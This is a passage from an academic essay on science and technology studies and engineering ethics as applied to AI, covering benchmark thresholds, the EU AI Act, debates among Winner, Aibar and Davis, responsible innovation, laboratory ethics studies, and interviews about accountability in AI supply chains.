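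Governments use even rougher representations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A regulator can check this number more easily than a model's abilities, which can differ greatly between two models trained with the same amount of computing. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), benchmarks will also be very important in classifying models under the Act. By classifying models, the Act created a new kind of thing, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", much as conservation rules had created the endangered elephant.

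The category creates new identities. A company whose model falls within it becomes a provider with special duties to test for risks and report serious incidents, while a rival whose model falls just below the threshold does not. Thresholds can also divide users. If a developer let approved biologists ask questions that it blocked for everyone else, it would be deciding who counted as a legitimate scientist, and a talented amateur might have no way to qualify.

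*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that a small number of academic laboratories, industry consortia and individual organisations produce most of the serious tests of leading models, and that most of these testers have some tie of employment, funding or access to the developers they assess. Such ties are hard to avoid, since nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. The ties give outsiders a good reason to want to see how the testers reached their results, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

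Discourse matters most when a result leaves the laboratory. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that people use benchmarks to sort models into "safe" and "unsafe", and that many benchmarks have become de facto standards. The statement "this model scored below our threshold for viruses" is narrow and testable. If a company shortens it to "this model is safe", customers may not realise that nobody tested it for, say, fraud.

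Once a score has consequences, people also begin to work towards it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) discusses feedback that undermines testing once companies use results to compete. A company wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark and may build its model to suit the test. The same team may also run tests for dangerous abilities, where the company may prefer a low score and so has less reason to try hard to bring out everything the model can do.

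People also have to decide what to do when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Another company could have kept its existing safeguards in the face of the same uncertainty.

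### What a political account would contain

Jasanoff's thesis supports an ethical argument, although she did not write a code for engineers. People who help set the terms on which others live owe those others an account of what they have done. Engineers who design the virus test help decide who may use a powerful model and what risk everyone else will bear, so they owe an account to the public as well as to their employer and profession.

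A professional account would explain whether the test was valid, whether the engineers ran it carefully and how uncertain the result is. A political account would also explain why the limit was 50 per cent, who would be exposed if it was too high and who would lose something useful if it was too low. This account would have to be clear enough for outsiders to dispute. In its code, the IEEE already asks members to help society understand what new technologies can do. Co-production implies that the public also needs to understand the choices behind the measurements.

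Under social shaping, engineers owed a justification to the people whose problem they had not chosen to solve, such as defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged. Co-production implies a broader duty to give an account to everybody who lives under the rule, including people it never harms.

The argument depends on the claim that engineers helped cause a social arrangement, and critics can object that co-production is too loose to support it. Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom for interpreting complicated events rather than a full theory with laws and predictions. In the histories she favours, causes and effects are "braided together", and she thinks the idea needs illustration more than proof. If knowledge and social order always shape each other, it is hard to imagine a history that would count against the thesis.

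The general thesis may well be untestable, but historians can test the particular accounts it inspires. In colonial Mauritius, small planters grew a heavy sugar cane called Uba that contained little sugar, and the factories paid for it by weight. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for it, and the planters rioted. The colonial government ended the dispute by giving the planters new hybrid canes with a better yield. A historian could refute the last of these causal claims by showing, for example, that the unrest had ended for some other reason before the canes arrived.

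French psychologists invented the modern intelligence test, but schools and employers in the United States took it up widely to sort people, while France relied more on standardised state schooling to judge merit. The historian John Carson attributes the difference to the two countries' ideas of equality. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the test alone cannot explain why it was taken up so widely in the United States.

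To hold engineers responsible, we need to ask whether the outcome would have been different if they had chosen differently. In the virus example it would, because the model passes the limit on one count and not on the other. If it had scored 20 per cent on the first count and 30 on the second, the choice would not have affected its release. Co-production gives a reason to look for political consequences in a scoring rule, but only a comparison like this can show that a particular rule had them.

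A more serious objection is that the argument gives engineers the duty of legislators without their authority. Legislators may make rules for strangers because voters chose them and can remove them, but nobody elected the engineers who wrote the virus test. If engineers accept a duty to shape public order well, they may start designing for the society they prefer. A team that distrusted the public could quietly count five attempts, while a team that believed in open access could count one. Citizens who disagreed could not vote either team out.

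A team that used the customary count without thinking would affect the public just as much, so telling engineers to keep out of politics would not solve the problem. But the objection does refute the idea that engineers should decide such questions for everyone. Engineers still have a duty to explain, as people who lack the authority to decide often do. Government statisticians don't set economic policy, yet they publish how they define unemployment because ministers and voters act on the figure. An engineer could similarly report both 40 and 62 per cent, explain that choosing between them depends partly on how much risk people should bear, and pass the decision to someone entitled to make it.

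It is often unclear who has a public mandate to make decisions about AI. A chief executive has authority over the staff but no more of a public mandate than they do. The AI Act comes closer to providing one, because the European Commission can change the computing threshold, and the elected European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. Advocates of responsible innovation would involve the public earlier, when engineers can still change the design.

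A full account can also be dangerous. A company that published the virus questions with the model's best answers might help the people it was worried about. It could instead give the details to a regulator or an independent examiner and tell the public which counts it had considered, what limit it had set and who had approved the release. Citizens would then know whom to challenge, even if they never saw the questions.

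## Can an account of how technology is made say what engineers ought to do?

The arguments from the bicycle, the hospital and the virus test each needed a moral principle from outside STS. Many philosophers since David Hume would have expected this, because they hold that a description of what people do cannot by itself entail what they ought to do.

It is harder to say whether STS helps engineers who already have moral principles. Langdon Winner, who had argued that bridges and power stations have political qualities, came to think that the field's most influential school offered such engineers very little help.

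### Winner's complaints and a reply

Winner criticized social constructivism, the approach of Pinch, Bijker and others who explain a technology through the groups that shaped it. He presented his criticism to the Society for Philosophy and Technology in 1991 and published its best-known version in 1993 as *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. The fullest reply from a philosopher of technology may be Aibar's *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (1996). Aibar thought Winner had misread the constructivists but agreed with part of his criticism.

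Winner complained that constructivists explain where a technology came from and then lose interest in its consequences. Pinch and Bijker's history of the safety bicycle stops in 1898, when the design had settled, and leaves out how cheap bicycles then affected towns and the people in them. Aibar replies that constructivists never called such questions pointless and want to study how technology and society affect each other. In 1996 that was more a plan than an achievement, and engineers need the results, because knowing that a road junction could have been different is little use without knowing who gets hurt at it.

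Winner also asked about people who never had a say, and about decisions that never reached anyone's agenda. Klein and Kleinman later made the same point about relevant social groups. Aibar answers that ideas such as Bijker's technological frames help researchers find those missing decisions. He adds that if people other than engineers have shaped technologies before, nothing in principle prevents weaker groups from doing so, though he admits that in practice they often lack the power and resources.

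Critics also complained that the constructivists described the quarrels of particular groups but missed the lasting patterns underneath, such as the demands of a market economy or a society's habit of adjusting its aims to suit its machines. According to Klein and Kleinman, most later critics focused on this omission of the rules and differences in power that govern how groups deal with one another. Suppose ten companies each release a product early because they expect the others to. A historian could attend every design meeting at one company and still miss the explanation, which is the competition between companies. Aibar says little about this complaint. It may be the one that matters most for engineers, since it implies that the important choice is sometimes not theirs.

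Winner's last complaint was that constructivists take no moral stand. He wanted a "core of moral concerns from which to criticize or oppose" a pattern of technological development. Without one, he feared, interpretive flexibility would lead to indifference, because if every group sees a different machine, a scholar has no reason to side with the people it injures.

Aibar thinks this confuses two kinds of relativism. Constructivists refuse to explain a machine's success by saying that it worked better, but it doesn't follow that they think every machine is equally good for everyone. He is right, because a historian can ask why doctors practised bloodletting without assuming that it worked or failed, and still reject it as a treatment.

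Aibar's positive proposal is weaker. He denies that anyone has a privileged position from which to judge technologies, and he says that weaker groups usually know their own interests and need practical resources more than moral advice. But he also wants the groups to deal with one another more democratically, and democracy is a moral standard. A factory owner who preferred to decide alone could ask where that standard came from. The proposal also wouldn't help an engineer who faced two well-organised groups with opposite demands. Aibar concedes at the end that his colleagues had shown too little explicit concern with politics, and he warns that their work could become purely academic.

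Herkert thought much of it already had. In *Engineering ethics and STS subcultures*, he traces mainstream scholars' lack of interest in engineering ethics to a long-standing split between the scholarly and activist wings of STS. One scholar called activists in engineering ethics "shit shovelers". Herkert argues that the activists are much more likely than the scholars to change how engineers learn and work, because they already have ties to the profession, and he urges the two wings to make peace. His forecast is plausible, but he was hardly neutral, and having ties to engineers is not the same as influencing them. If he is right, Winner's last complaint applies to only one wing of the field. But the activists already had their moral commitments and did not get them from case studies of how technologies such as the bicycle were made.

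### A steel beam with a score

At a 2010 conference on professional ethics, Davis heard talks by Jasanoff and by Donna Riley, an engineer who wants her profession to serve social justice. In *Davis Discussant Remarks* (2010), he called both talks "too abstract to be either persuasive or useful to engineers". He thought they showed the great weakness of STS, that its scholars did not understand how engineering differs from science and from technology in general.

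Davis holds that engineers have a distinctive way of working that began in France in the late 1600s. They measure carefully, put problems into mathematical form, find the relevant variables or good substitutes for them, and write standards. His model for measuring social justice is LEED, a rating system for green buildings. He wants an engineer to be able to say that one steel beam has a social justice score of 7 and its competitor a score of 2.

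Davis has a good reason for saying this, though it sounds absurd at first. No engineer in Chicago can work out alone whether ordering a certain beam will help or harm the poor, because the chain of causes is too long. Engineers can't trace every cause of an unsafe building alone either, so they rely on inspections, labels and certificates that other people have developed. Davis thinks they will need the same for justice.

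Davis's example of good intentions without such a system is a packet of chemicals that purifies drinking water. Procter & Gamble made the packets in the United States and, after failing to create a market for them, gave them away in very poor places. Davis admired the chemistry but had no idea how the packets affected justice. They might go to the people who needed them most, or to those who lived near a supply centre or had the most guns. The company might also move on to another cause one day.

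In that passage, Davis agrees with the STS scholars that the packet's value depends on who distributes it and for how long. They disagree about what to give an engineer who accepts this, and Davis is right that a lecture about it is not enough. However, he was judging the field by two talks, and he acknowledged that philosophers do not understand social justice well. He said the standards would have to come from philosophers, economists, manufacturers, regulators and the poor working together, so STS is not solely to blame for the missing score.

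A score can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the first beam earns its 7 because the mill pays good wages, although its smoke drifts over a poor neighbourhood. Whoever wrote the standard decided how much smoke a good wage makes up for. Using the score saves engineers a great deal of work because they no longer have to make that decision, but they may forget that anybody made it. The same is true of traffic engineers who count vehicles per hour.

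### Borrowing norms from ethics

In 2006 the Dutch philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Peter-Paul Verbeek proposed that ethicists use STS to learn what happens during design, where moral questions arise that nobody has labelled as moral. They also proposed that STS researchers draw on ethics for norms, which their own field lacked.

*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006), from the same collection, shows how this could work. It starts from the idea of a script, Akrich and Latour's term for the way a device prescribes what its users do. Drivers slow down for a speed bump because hitting it fast can damage the car, and people throw away a plastic cup because it does not survive repeated washing. Scholars had mostly used the idea descriptively, but Verbeek draws a moral conclusion from it. Ethics is about how people should act, and a design partly settles that for its users, so engineers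 are doing ethics whether or not they mean to.

Designs affect what people perceive as well as what they do. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who have the scan therefore see their unborn child partly as a possible patient whose birth they could prevent.

Someone who wanted to derive a duty from this example could start with the medical-ethics norm that parents should be free to decide whether they want such information. The study of scanning shows where the norm applies, since parents who came only to see the baby may receive the information anyway. A designer who accepted the norm would have a reason to let clinics hide the measurement until parents ask for it. This argument needs the study to draw attention to the neck measurement and the norm to establish that the parents' freedom matters.

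One difficulty Verbeek sees is that designers can't be sure how people will use a product. Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter for people who were hard of hearing or blind, but the public put them to other uses. Verbeek recommends that designers try to analyse a product's influence in advance and involve users and other affected people in the process, as constructive technology assessment aims to do. Designers who used these methods would foresee many ordinary unintended uses, but they probably would not have foreseen how the public would use the telephone.

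The other difficulty is that deliberately steering people's behaviour is itself morally questionable. Some cars, for example, won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt. Verbeek believes that some designs of this kind are acceptable but recognises that they remind people of Orwell's Big Brother. Engineers can't avoid influencing people, since even a careless design affects behaviour, but they can at least prefer forms of influence that people can notice and object to, such as speed bumps.

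A borrowed norm is also only as well supported as the ethics it comes from. Some disability advocates would reject the view that parents' freedom is the main issue in prenatal testing, and a study of ultrasound machines could not show that they were wrong. Engineers can't leave the argument to ethicists either. *Ethics, Technology Assessment and Industy* points out that comparing the trade-offs between alternative designs is a moral task that requires engineering knowledge, and adds that scholars have not agreed on a basis for determining engineers' responsibility for such decisions.

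### Rules for deciding

People who can't agree on the right outcome may still agree on a fair way to reach one. Responsible innovation relies on this possibility. As described by Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, it asks researchers and the institutions around them to develop four capacities:

- Anticipation means thinking in advance about what an innovation might do, including effects nobody intends.
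- Inclusion means involving people besides the innovators and their funders.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and purposes.
- Responsiveness means being willing to change course as a result.

The main British funder of engineering research adopted a version under the headings anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The responsibility involved is forward-looking.

Winner, the field's severest critic, helped to supply the norm behind this approach. In 1977 he argued that technology is a form of legislation because it sets rules that people have to live by. If so, people should be able to take part in making it, as they do in making laws. Stilgoe and Guston count this argument among the approach's sources.

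The standard does rule some things out. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to write guidelines for the new techniques of genetic modification. Many scientists still admire the meeting as a model of self-government, but STS scholars have objected that the biologists discussed health and safety while passing over economic and political questions, and so were poorly prepared for later controversies about industrial biotechnology. More recently, the Netherlands abandoned a plan to install smart energy meters after officials realised too late how much people worried about privacy. In both cases, inviting more people into the discussion earlier would probably have helped.

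But a good procedure can still leave engineers without an answer. Suppose the makers of the hospital triage model consult everyone. Patients want more alerts, so the nurses miss nobody, while the nurses want fewer, so they can deal with the ones they get. Responsiveness requires the company to act on what it hears, but doesn't specify which group it should follow. One European official, René von Schomberg, filled this gap by tying responsible innovation to the values behind European Union policy, which include social justice, sustainable development and a competitive market economy. Those values have some democratic backing in Europe, but they conflict with one another, and an engineer in Seoul has no special reason to accept them.

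Institutions may also follow the procedure for the wrong reasons. Stilgoe and Guston report that European policymakers were partly trying to avoid another public revolt like the one against genetically modified crops. An official with that motive might treat consultation as a way to obtain consent. In *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) complain that social scientists often join technical projects late and do peripheral work, even though everyone praises the idea of including them. This is the judgement of 21 researchers at Swedish institutions, not a survey, but they include physicists and chemists as well as social scientists.

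### Values as limits

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) comes closest to what Davis asked for. Basir, an electrical engineer, applies control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits by measuring and correcting it, as a thermostat does with a room. Basir's system includes both an AI model and the people who use it. Engineers monitor the system, and they or the software intervene when it crosses a limit.

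One of his examples is fairness in medical triage. The engineers first break fairness down into parts, such as equal access and equal rates of error. They choose an indicator for each part, and then set a limit. For two groups of patients, A and B, a limit on unequal error could be

|FNR_A − FNR_B| ≤ ε

where FNR is the false negative rate, here the share of dangerously ill patients whom the model misses, and ε is the largest gap the hospital will accept. Engineers can build such limits into training by adjusting the model repeatedly according to the rule

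θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ Σ ∇cᵢ(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's internal settings, L for its error on its main task, and each cᵢ for a quantity the engineers want to keep low, such as the gap between the groups. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the settings towards lower error and a smaller gap. The number η sets the size of each step, and λ sets how much the gap counts compared with the error.

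This rule keeps pushing the gap down even when it is already below ε, and may leave it above ε if λ is small. In effect, λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fairness, and the rule doesn't enforce ε as a limit. Basir therefore also describes a projection step, which moves the model back into the permitted region whenever it leaves. Another rule sends a case to a person when the model's uncertainty is too high. Once the model is in use, auditors monitor the indicators and can trigger a return to an earlier version, and a governing body makes the final decision.

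An engineer can build all this, which is an improvement on telling her to be fair. But the limit may not match what the people who chose it intended. Suppose each group has 100 dangerously ill patients and ε is 0.05.

| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Model improved for B | 10 | 15 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Model made worse for A | 15 | 20 | 0.05 | 35 |

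Both changes satisfy the limit, but in the last row the engineers achieve fairness by missing five more patients in group A, without helping anyone in group B. A further limit on the number of patients missed in each group would prevent this, and Basir does list minimising harm as part of fairness. But someone still has to notice, without help from the formula, that the first limit is not enough.

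Monitoring is unreliable when the numbers are small. If the model misses 10 per cent of dangerously ill patients in both groups, and the hospital sees 50 such patients from each group every month, the measured gap in miss rates will exceed 0.05 in about two months out of five by chance alone. The hospital could wait for a year's data before acting, but a real injustice might continue in the meantime.

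Basir leaves the question of which values matter to be decided through participatory or institutional processes. His method therefore begins roughly where responsible innovation ends, and it will have no indicator for anyone those processes leave out. His examples, which also include loans and self-driving vehicles, illustrate the method but do not test whether it makes hospitals or banks fairer.

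### Questions at the laboratory bench

Erik Fisher, an STS scholar at Arizona State University, developed an approach that begins with engineers' own decisions. He called it midstream modulation because it takes place during research, after funders have made their decisions upstream and before regulators make theirs downstream. A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, follows the work and regularly asks researchers about their decisions as they make them.

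The questions follow a simple four-part protocol. The researcher names an upcoming decision, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) gives the example of a student who decides not to repeat a gel run, a routine test that separates molecules. At first the student's reasons are time and money. Further questions may bring out the supervisor's expectations, or a worry about whether anyone could verify the result.

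This partly answers both Winner and Davis, because the norms come from the researchers and the discussion concerns whatever they are working on that day. The weakness is that a researcher who has never thought about some group of people may not start just because someone asks what else is relevant. The visitor can prompt her to think about them, but then the norms no longer come only from her. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, maintain that the protocol prevents visitors from introducing their own values. That is hard to accept entirely, since a researcher who hears a visitor's questions about society every week will soon guess what the visitor cares about. Schuurbiers was more open about this and said he was deliberately trying to widen what the researchers took into account.

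Fisher developed the method during a three-year study, which Schuurbiers treats as a pilot that tested whether the method was possible and useful. The US National Science Foundation then funded a coordinated set of twenty laboratory studies. Schuurbiers contributed two of them, at Delft in the Netherlands in 2008 and at Arizona State in 2009. Eight doctoral students in molecular biology took part. He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory with four of them for twelve weeks. For comparison, he only interviewed the other four, at the beginning and end.

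Schuurbiers reports that the students reflected on the values behind their research as well as on how to do it better, and he lists seventeen ethical topics that came up. Seven of the nine topics about everyday conduct, such as safety rules and scientific integrity, arose with all four students. Only two of the eight broader topics did: the social relevance of research and the temptation to promise too much in a grant proposal. Because he asked many of the questions himself, the list is a better record of what students will discuss with an interested visitor than of what they think about when he is away. It also doesn't show that any experiment turned out differently.

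In the 2026 study, Yaddanapudi and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour. They recruited five early-career researchers from a large German project on COVID-19, and four completed the twelve weeks. One at first counted only project partners and companies as stakeholders, but by the end included anyone who uses public spaces. The same researcher also began redistributing project money within the research group. Another looked for ways to make a product cheaper after considering who could afford it.

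The fullest example in Yaddanapudi and colleagues is a researcher who at first regarded public talks as time lost from the laboratory. In the second week the researcher was saying that science is "for the world", and in the twelfth promised to take part in an open day. By then the researcher had also been delighted to receive "very nice reflections from the public". That feedback could explain the change in attitude just as well as the weekly questions could.

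A comparison group would help to separate these causes, but none is described in this study. Schuurbiers had one, but groups of four can show very little. Suppose he had assigned his eight students at random and a judge had then decided which of them had changed. If all four of the students he worked with had changed and none of the others had, chance alone would produce that result once in 70 times. If three of his four had changed and one of the others had, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Doctoral students also mature over three months whether or not they work with a philosopher.

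### A laboratory where nobody mentioned ethics

In *Ethics as a rare bird*, Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) observed an academic engineering laboratory of about 70 people to see what engineers do unprompted. One of the researchers visited over three months, daily in the first week and then about once a week, as well as for scheduled meetings. People in the laboratory talked a lot, wandering into each other's discussions, and the professor might look at a student's results in passing. The researcher recorded nineteen activities, from chance conversations to seminars, and ethics did not come up in any of them.

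The team had planned to study ethical decisions and then try to improve them, and they call the project a failure. They then tried to draw the subject out more gently, through interviews based on Fisher's protocol and a group discussion to which they invited six leading members of the laboratory. The members were not indifferent to ethics, but their answers in interviews were vague. In the discussion they showed a narrow idea of engineering ethics and tended to pass responsibility to others.

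This finding comes from one observer in one laboratory, with limited access to some of the rooms. It also seems to contradict Schuurbiers, who concluded that researchers often deal with moral and social issues but don't call them that. Lee and colleagues were looking for value judgements of any kind, so they can't have missed ethics merely because nobody used the word. Both findings make sense if researchers make many decisions that involve values but seldom discuss them as such. In that case, a visitor trained in STS could help simply by pointing out those decisions. Davis could draw the opposite lesson from the same lack of discussion, because a written standard works even when nobody raises the subject.

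Engineers in companies may behave differently. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that few people had tried midstream modulation in industry, where much AI engineering now takes place. A related method has been used in healthcare AI. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* recommends that ethicists and social scientists attend a project's regular meetings and, if possible, work in the same place as its developers. The ethicists and social scientists also analyse the moral issues themselves instead of leaving this to the developers, which brings the method closer to van de Poel and Verbeek's proposal.

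Even scientists who reflect on their work may not produce a different technology. Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, welcomed Schuurbiers's results but doubted that they would last unless funders and other institutions changed too. He contrasted them with the British controversy over genetically modified crops. From about 1996 to 2004, protesters campaigned against the crops and destroyed field trials. In 2004 the main public funder of plant science published a review in which it took their concerns seriously and called for more research on other ways to improve crops. By 2007 it had begun to redirect its money, which gave scientists different questions to work on without a philosopher visiting them. Social scientists helped by explaining to the funder that many people objected to private control of the food supply as well as to the risks.

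### What evidence would settle it

A large experiment could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign engineering teams to three groups. One group would have weekly sessions with a visitor trained in STS, another would spend the same time discussing a professional code with an ethicist, and the third would work as usual. Researchers would need to assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other. The group discussing the code is the most important comparison, because any weekly conversation about the public might do some good, even without STS. Assessors who did not know which group each team was in would compare the teams' designs before and after the sessions, and again a year later.

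Such an experiment would have to be much bigger than any study in this literature. Suppose that one project in five would change in a way that mattered to outsiders without a visitor, and two in five would change with one. Researchers would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If all twenty of the National Science Foundation's studies had followed Schuurbiers's design, they would have engaged 40 researchers and compared them with 40 others.

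The assessors would also need to know what counted as an improvement. A team might respond to the visits by sending the nurses more alerts, or fewer, and the records would show a change either way. The organisers would have to choose a moral standard before they began, perhaps with help from nurses and patients, and no result could show that they had chosen the right one. The experiment could show whether STS helps engineers notice and act on duties they and others already accept. If teams that discussed the code did just as well, Davis would have good grounds for telling engineers to spend their time on standards instead.

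## How much can AI engineers steer what they build?

According to the professional view, engineers should refuse dangerous work. According to the arguments from STS, they should consider other designs, check the setting and explain their measurements. All of this requires some power over the product, and without it, noticing a moral question is of little use. Researchers have mostly studied that power by asking engineers about it, so they know more about how much power engineers think they have than about how much they actually have.

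### Somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. They included four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source software, and employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff. The interviewees accepted that AI could do harm, but usually thought somebody at an earlier or later stage of production should deal with it.

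Widder and Nafus trace much of this attitude to modularity. Since the 1970s programmers have divided large systems into modules so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. This is often a sensible way to write software, but it causes problems when engineers treat the people their software affects as another module that someone else is looking after.

Engineers gave different reasons for placing responsibility elsewhere, depending on their position in the supply chain. A researcher with a general method for improving models could think of no worrying use for it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Further along the chain, an engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components didn't take full responsibility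 for those components, and he expected the client who deployed the finished service to deal with any bias. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients worked much closer to the users, but he was glad that programme managers kept him out of conversations with them. Widder and Nafus had the impression that these engineers were stating what they took to be facts rather than making excuses.

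Orr and Davis (2020) found something similar when they interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, government and universities, for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. (This is the sociologist Jenny Davis, not the philosopher Michael Davis.) The practitioners accepted some responsibility but described themselves as mediators. Employers and clients set the terms of a project, users did what they liked with the result, and some systems kept changing after release. The practitioners understood the technology better than their employers did but had less power to decide what to do with it.

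Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identify four difficulties people face in making sense of AI, one of which is assigning responsibility for its effects on society. They also describe a debate over whether experts design AI systems from the top down or abilities emerge as companies add computing power. An engineer who takes the second view may find it hard to see a model's behaviour as anybody's decision, even though somebody chose the training data and approved the release.

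These studies are good evidence of how engineers explain their position but weak evidence of how common each explanation is, because none used a random sample. Widder and Nafus found some interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, and all but one of the 27 identified as men. All the interviews took place by 2023, before companies began handing long programming tasks to AI agents. Engineers may also overestimate or underestimate how much control they have.

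### Where engineers did change something

One engineer told Widder and Nafus about a job that her team never finished. The team usually helped companies check product quality by camera. Then a client asked it to track the movements of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". She looked through the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have recorded a worker who stopped to rest as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the job, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away.

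The team had real power, but it depended on luck. She may have been the only person who watched the videos, and if the work had gone to a less curious colleague, the team might have delivered the software. The client could also have hired another firm.

Another interviewee's team supplied tools for detecting faces in pictures. The team removed parts that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. This made misuse harder, but a determined customer could still build such a system. The interviewees generally believed that engineers have more control the closer a product is to a particular use. That is true of control over any one use, but engineers who build general tools affect many more uses. If 100 of a tool's 10,000 customers would misuse it, and an obstacle deters a fifth of them, the engineer who adds it prevents 20 misuses, while an engineer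 who works for one of those customers can prevent only one.

Sometimes somebody else had the power to decide. One company's leaders cancelled two large contracts for ethical reasons, and an engineer on the team that held the contracts learned of it from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

Ruster names perceived neutrality, organisational culture, modularity and a lack of power to act as barriers to responsible practice. The interviews contain examples of the first two. The man who compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment was appealing to neutrality. As for culture, one engineer said he had no time in his working week for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked him to worry about it. Several teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors.

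Ruster also describes four levels at which people in an organisation could remove these barriers: its purposes, its rules and incentives, its working processes and the settings of its algorithms. The barriers occur at all four levels, but the technical tools that companies favour don't reach all of them. An engineer can use a fairness toolkit to adjust a model, for instance, but the toolkit doesn't give the engineer time to use it. Written policies have a similar weakness. A study of the 1,000 largest American firms in the 1990s, which Ruster cites, found that most had adopted ethics policies but that they differed greatly in how far they put them into practice.

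Green (2021) accuses technology ethics of "a myopic focus on individual engineers and technology design". The case of the man with no time in his week supports that criticism, since a longer list of duties would not have given him more time. But the garment case suggests that individual engineers still matter, because one of them saw what the client was asking for. An organisation that wants to learn about such requests needs engineers who look for them, as well as managers who will listen to what those engineers report.

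### Located accountability

Companies often respond to these problems by requiring engineers to fill in checklists of the harms their system could do. Widder and Nafus object that a checklist assumes someone can see and control the whole chain. They prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called located accountability. Suchman held that everyone sees a technology from a particular position and knows only part of what matters. Building a system therefore means "entry into the networks of working relations" around it, and its builders are accountable for how they deal with the people they are connected to.

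One interviewee was a student writing software to detect cancer in X-ray images. He didn't know what an X-ray machine looked like, or how the amount of light in it affected his data. He could have filled in a form about the limits of the data without learning much, but a radiographer could have explained them. On Suchman's view, he had a duty to find the radiographer, but not to foresee every possible harm by himself.

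Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put the idea into practice, which differ in how much modularity they keep. The mildest uses model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and known faults. Developers usually write a card once and don't update it. Widder and Nafus propose that each team that receives the model add what it has learned. The triage company and its customers could do this with their assumptions about staffing. This would take little effort, but people outside the supply chain, including patients, still could not contribute.

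A company could go further and strengthen its links with suppliers and customers. Customers could ask whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it were paid fairly. Buyers of physical goods often ask similar questions, and contracts could make the answers binding. One obstacle is that companies can face pressure not to be candid. Widder and Nafus cite a study of AI start-ups whose founders in effect had to hide their ethics work from investors, who did not want them to admit to any limitations.

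The most radical choice is to give up modularity and build software with the people who will use it. The anthropologist Mary Gray and her colleagues did this with community health workers in North Carolina. They met weekly for 19 months, and less intensively for another six, to produce a patient intake form. This work is slow, and nobody could do it for every user of a general-purpose language model. Widder and Nafus have not tested whether any of the three choices reduces harm. Strengthening the links looks the most promising for large AI developers, because it reaches people beyond the engineering team without requiring the developer to know every user.

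### What engineers believe, and what they learned

The sociologist Erin Cech has surveyed practising engineers about whether technologies can be biased. Vinson reports in *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?* that about a third did not believe they could. Engineers who strongly separated technical work from social, political and cultural concerns were less likely to recognise bias or to consider it their responsibility. The study appears to be *When the Watchdogs Look Away*, which Cech's University of Michigan staff profile, *Erin Cech*, lists as forthcoming in *Social Forces*.

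A third is a large share, but it may not measure belief in the neutrality thesis well. Some people use "biased" only for prejudiced people, so an engineer could deny that a low bridge is biased and still agree that it keeps bus passengers away from the beach. Vinson does not give the wording of the question or the number of respondents. The survey also covered engineers in general, and those who build AI have heard far more about bias than most.

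Engineers may be more likely to notice ethical issues if they have been trained in their responsibility for public welfare. Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, surveyed a representative sample of American engineers about this training. More than 500 took part, according to an article Cech co-wrote for The Conversation. Those who had received formal training were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. Training in engineering classes was most clearly linked to these outcomes, while training at work or through professional societies had little link to them. In the University of Michigan's *Educating people first engineers* (2024), Cech says that only about a third of engineers had received this training in their engineering degrees, and nearly a third had never received any.

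The classes may not have caused the difference. Students who already care about the public may choose programmes that teach the subject, pay more attention to it and remember it better. To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of 600 surveyed engineers care a great deal about the public, and that 40 per cent of those have noticed a problem at work, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that training changes neither figure.

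| | Care a great deal | Care less | Noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember training | 150 | 50 | 60 + 10 = 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Don't remember any | 150 | 250 | 60 + 50 = 110 of 400 (27.5%) |

In this example, the engineers who remember training are 27 per cent more likely to have noticed a problem, which is close to the real result, even though the training did nothing. Cech and Finelli used regression to adjust for other differences between people, but regression can adjust only for what a survey measures, and few surveys can measure how much somebody cared about the public at eighteen. Causation could also run the other way, since facing a problem at work gives an engineer a reason to remember the lecture about it.

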